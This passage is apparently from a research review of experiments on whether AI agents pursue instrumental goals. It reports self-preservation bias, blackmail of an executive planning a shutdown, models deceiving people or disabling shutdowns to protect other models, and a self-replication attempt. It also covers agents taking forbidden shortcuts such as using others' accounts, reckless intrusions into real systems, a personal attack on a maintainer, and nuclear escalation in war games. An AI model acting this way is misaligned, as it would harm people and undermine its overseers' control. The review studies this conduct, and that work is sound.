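Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, tested for self-preservation by looking for inconsistency instead of resistance. They showed 23 models the test scores of an old system and a slightly better new one, and asked each model twice whether to upgrade, once playing the old system and once playing the new one. A model showed bias if it defended whichever system it was playing. Thirteen did so in more than 40 per cent of 1,000 scenarios.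 They typically invented switching costs when they played the old system and dismissed the same costs when they played the new one.

This bias weakened when models reasoned more. The rate fell from 77 to 33 per cent between a version of Qwen3 that answers at once and one that reasons first, and from 70 to 38 per cent as OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used more reasoning. This suggests that the bias came mostly from the models playing an assigned role, rather than from careful reasoning about means. They may also have recognised that the question was a test. Telling the reasoning version of Qwen3 that it was being evaluated cut its bias further, from 33 to 20 per cent.

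Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed bias in only 3.5 per cent of cases, but when given real test results, it also agreed to let weaker models replace it. Migliarini and colleagues suspect that its training made it too deferential. A low bias score therefore doesn't show that a model has weighed the evidence well.

Training models more heavily for results might have the opposite effect. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), by Yufei He and colleagues, compared models trained partly by rewarding correct solutions, such as OpenAI's o1, with models trained mainly on people's ratings of their answers. The first group pursued unrequested instrumental goals more often, and one model in it that was given the task of making money tried to replicate itself. However, the scenarios invited such behaviour, and the companies' training methods differed in many other ways.

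Training text can make models more or less inclined to protect themselves. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes a model trained on short written answers about why an assistant's continued operation mattered. It later argued for its own continuation while working at a university help desk, though it didn't refuse orders or deceive anyone. Anthropic trained Claude on safety principles and on stories about well-behaved AIs. Chin reports that this training cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent in a test where the model could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. If a few stories can change the rate this much, the far larger number in models' original training data has probably influenced it too.

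Some agents protect other AIs. Fortune (2026) reported that researchers at two University of California campuses gave seven models a task that would lead to another model's shutdown. All seven acted to protect the other model, in some cases by deceiving people or disabling the shutdown. Saving another model does nothing for an agent's own survival, so the agents seem more likely to have been imitating human loyalty than reasoning about means to a goal. Another Fortune (2026) article described DeepMind experiments in which sabotage for the agent's own sake almost disappeared once the prompt stopped emphasising the importance of its goal. The prompts in the University of California study contained no such emphasis.

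In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025. They judged the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", which rates the strength of the evidence and is not an estimate of probability. None of the studies gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour in real use. The newer studies have many more trials and better controls, but are still run in simulations.

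### Shortcuts that help and shortcuts that don't

An experiment on rule-breaking gives the clearest evidence of reasoning about means. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave ten models seven office and computing jobs, each with an approved procedure and a shortcut that broke the rules. In one job, the agent had to keep a cloud service running on too small a budget, and the shortcut was to take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In other jobs, the shortcut was to keep a machine running past its shutdown or to use somebody else's account.

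The agents took a shortcut in 5.1 per cent of 1,680 runs. Two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of these cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. When the approved procedure worked and the rules banned the shortcut, agents took it in 4 of 210 runs. When the approved procedure could not succeed, they took the shortcut in 37 of 210. Telling them that success was critical made no difference.

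In the most useful comparison, the rules allowed the shortcut in every run. Agents took it in about 8 per cent of runs when it helped them finish the job, and in about half a per cent when it didn't. Because the permission was the same in both cases, obedience can't explain the difference, and it is hard to see why imitation would produce it. Today's agents therefore respond to whether an act is useful, at least for a task that somebody has just given them.

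This behavior falls well short of what the instrumental convergence thesis describes. The jobs were short, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no sign of coherent long-term planning against users. In most cases the agent had tried the approved procedure first and took a shortcut to finish the job. When they repeated the hardest version with the Gemini models, a reminder of the rules reduced shortcuts from 13 of 18 runs to 4.

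### Fish, pasture and pollution

Survival tests provide little evidence about whether an agent would look after anything besides itself. Giorgio Piatti and colleagues studied this in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) using GovSim, a game in which five copies of a model share a resource. The agents play fishers on a lake, shepherds on a pasture or factory owners who pollute the same water.

The lake starts with 100 tonnes of fish. Each month the fishers decide how much to catch, and the fish that remain then double, up to the lake's limit of 100 tonnes. The five fishers can safely catch 50 tonnes a month, or 10 each. If each takes 15, only 25 tonnes remain, which grow to 50 by the next month. If they all try to take 15 again, they empty the lake. The fish stock counts as having survived if it lasts a year.

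Only the largest models ever kept the shared resource from collapsing, and even the best did so in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. Agents that could talk to each other agreed on limits and overused the resource less. A newcomer who took too much increased inequality and sometimes ended cooperation. These results count against the argument that a capable AI would preserve a stable environment as a means to its goals, because the agents often failed to preserve the lake even though every fisher would have caught more over the year if it had survived.

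The failures seem to have come partly from poor foresight. Agents did better when the prompt included a sentence saying that the resource would shrink the next month if everyone took more than a stated amount. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) repeated the game and found that large models could preserve the resource with or without this sentence, while small ones failed without it. The sentence described a consequence without ordering agents to cooperate, so an agent that catches less after reading it is probably reasoning about means, or at least repeating reasoning that it has read. People have written a great deal about overfishing, so a large model may reproduce the usual solution without working it out.

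Greater ability doesn't always lead to more cooperation. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues studied a public goods game, in which every player benefits from a common fund but can gain more by letting others contribute. OpenAI's o1 models, which are trained to reason at length before acting, often contributed little, while some models without that training cooperated consistently. An agent that reasons better can see that a shared resource is worth preserving, but also that it would gain by leaving the work to others. Goldstein and Salib's traders and Kant's prosperous man face the same temptation. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) extends GovSim by letting agents change the rules they live under, which makes the game more relevant to social order.

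An agent that knows when to stop may still fail to do so. In *BioBlue* (2025), Roland Pihlakas and colleagues gave models simple text exercises in which more was not always better. A model might have to keep a quantity near a target (as a body regulates its temperature), harvest a resource without exhausting it, or balance two aims. Models often did well for many turns, then began to push one quantity as high as they could. Once they started, they usually didn't recover.

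The models had shown that they understood the task, so ignorance can't be the reason, and nobody had told them to maximise. They may have started copying patterns in their own earlier moves, or training may have given them a general habit of treating more as better. The exercises were artificial, but they reveal a weakness that short tests would miss. For the stability argument to hold over a long task, an AI would have to act thousands of times on its reason to preserve something.

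### Simulated wars

Models have done worst at keeping the peace. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five models in a simulation game. In each run, copies of one model governed eight imaginary countries for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models tended to escalate, even when the game began without a conflict. They built up arms and, in rare cases, launched nuclear weapons.

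The most violent model was a version of GPT-4 without OpenAI's training in following instructions and avoiding harm. It once justified a nuclear strike by saying little more than that its country had the weapons. Peace was equally useful to a country whichever model governed it, so the comparison suggests that much of the other models' restraint came from training. The models may have been imitating their training text when they escalated. Rivera and colleagues thought the tendency might come from the literature on international relations, which covers how wars start more than how countries avoid them.

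Newer models reason far better about an opponent, but this hasn't made them peaceful. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the political scientist Kenneth Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival leaders in 21 nuclear crises. At least one side used battlefield nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, though all-out nuclear attacks were rare. The models tried to deceive each other and guess each other's beliefs. They sometimes reduced the violence, but none ever gave in. Threats provoked retaliation more often than concessions.

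According to the bargaining model, some settlement should have suited both players. The AI models did respond to incentives. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games without a fixed end but became much more aggressive under a deadline, as expected of a player with no later rounds to protect. This looks like reasoning about means, though toward a goal the game had given it.

Neither experiment threatened anything the model needed, so an AI with something of its own to protect might behave differently. A nuclear exchange between imaginary countries doesn't damage the data centre that runs the game, and under the game's rules a leader loses by giving up territory but may not lose by destroying a city. These results are a good reason not to let current models advise on nuclear strategy, but they are weaker evidence about whether an AI would start a war that could cut off its own electricity.

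Models' recommendations also depend on details that should be irrelevant to the value of peace. The *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* (2025), by Benjamin Jensen and colleagues, tested seven models on 400 expert-written scenarios. Some models recommended escalation much more often than others, and the models tended to give more cautious advice to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. Learned associations with the countries' names seem a simpler explanation than differences in the countries' circumstances, which could also lead an agent that reasoned only about costs and benefits to treat them differently.

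### Real systems

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. The models had been led to expect a simulation, but Anthropic judged that they had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real.

Another Anthropic (2026) report describes an agent that proposed a change to a software library. When one of the library's volunteer maintainers rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. Such behaviour could damage the cooperation that shared software depends on, so an agent with a long-term interest in that software would have had good reason to avoid it. These agents seem to have focused on their immediate tasks. Their behaviour gives some support to the worry that an AI will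 treat people as obstacles, but almost none to the idea that it will already look after the wider system it relies on.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

None of these experiments varies everything that would be needed to tell the three explanations apart. A modified version of GovSim could do so. Suppose an agent has a long computing job and draws its power from a reservoir that it shares with simulated villagers. Researchers could give the agent its own power supply in half of the runs, so that it no longer needed the reservoir. They could also replace the village with unfamiliar symbols that follow the same rules, and compare models from before and after their training in obedience and caution. The explanations predict different results:

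| Why the agent conserves water | It gets its own supply | Symbols replace the village | It has had no training in obedience or caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| It reasons about means | It stops conserving | Little change | Little change, if it reasons equally well |
| It imitates human text | Little change, unless the story suggests otherwise | It conserves less | Little change |
| Training made it obedient or cautious | Little change | Little change, if it still recognises the harm | It conserves less |

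Most models would probably show a mixture of effects, so the size of each effect would matter more than whether it was present. If an agent conserved water in 80 per cent of runs when it needed the reservoir and 60 per cent when it didn't, researchers would need about 80 runs of each version to have a four in five chance of detecting the difference, and the Sugarscape study seems to have used six.

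They could then let the agent try to take over the reservoir and shut the villagers out, which is the choice on which the stability argument and the classical view disagree. By varying the chance of success, they could see whether the agent switched from sharing the reservoir to seizing it once seizing it became more useful to its job, as Shulman's comparison predicts for a maximiser. A model that kept sharing even when seizure was certain to succeed would be safer to live with, but its restraint would come from something other than the usefulness of a stable society.
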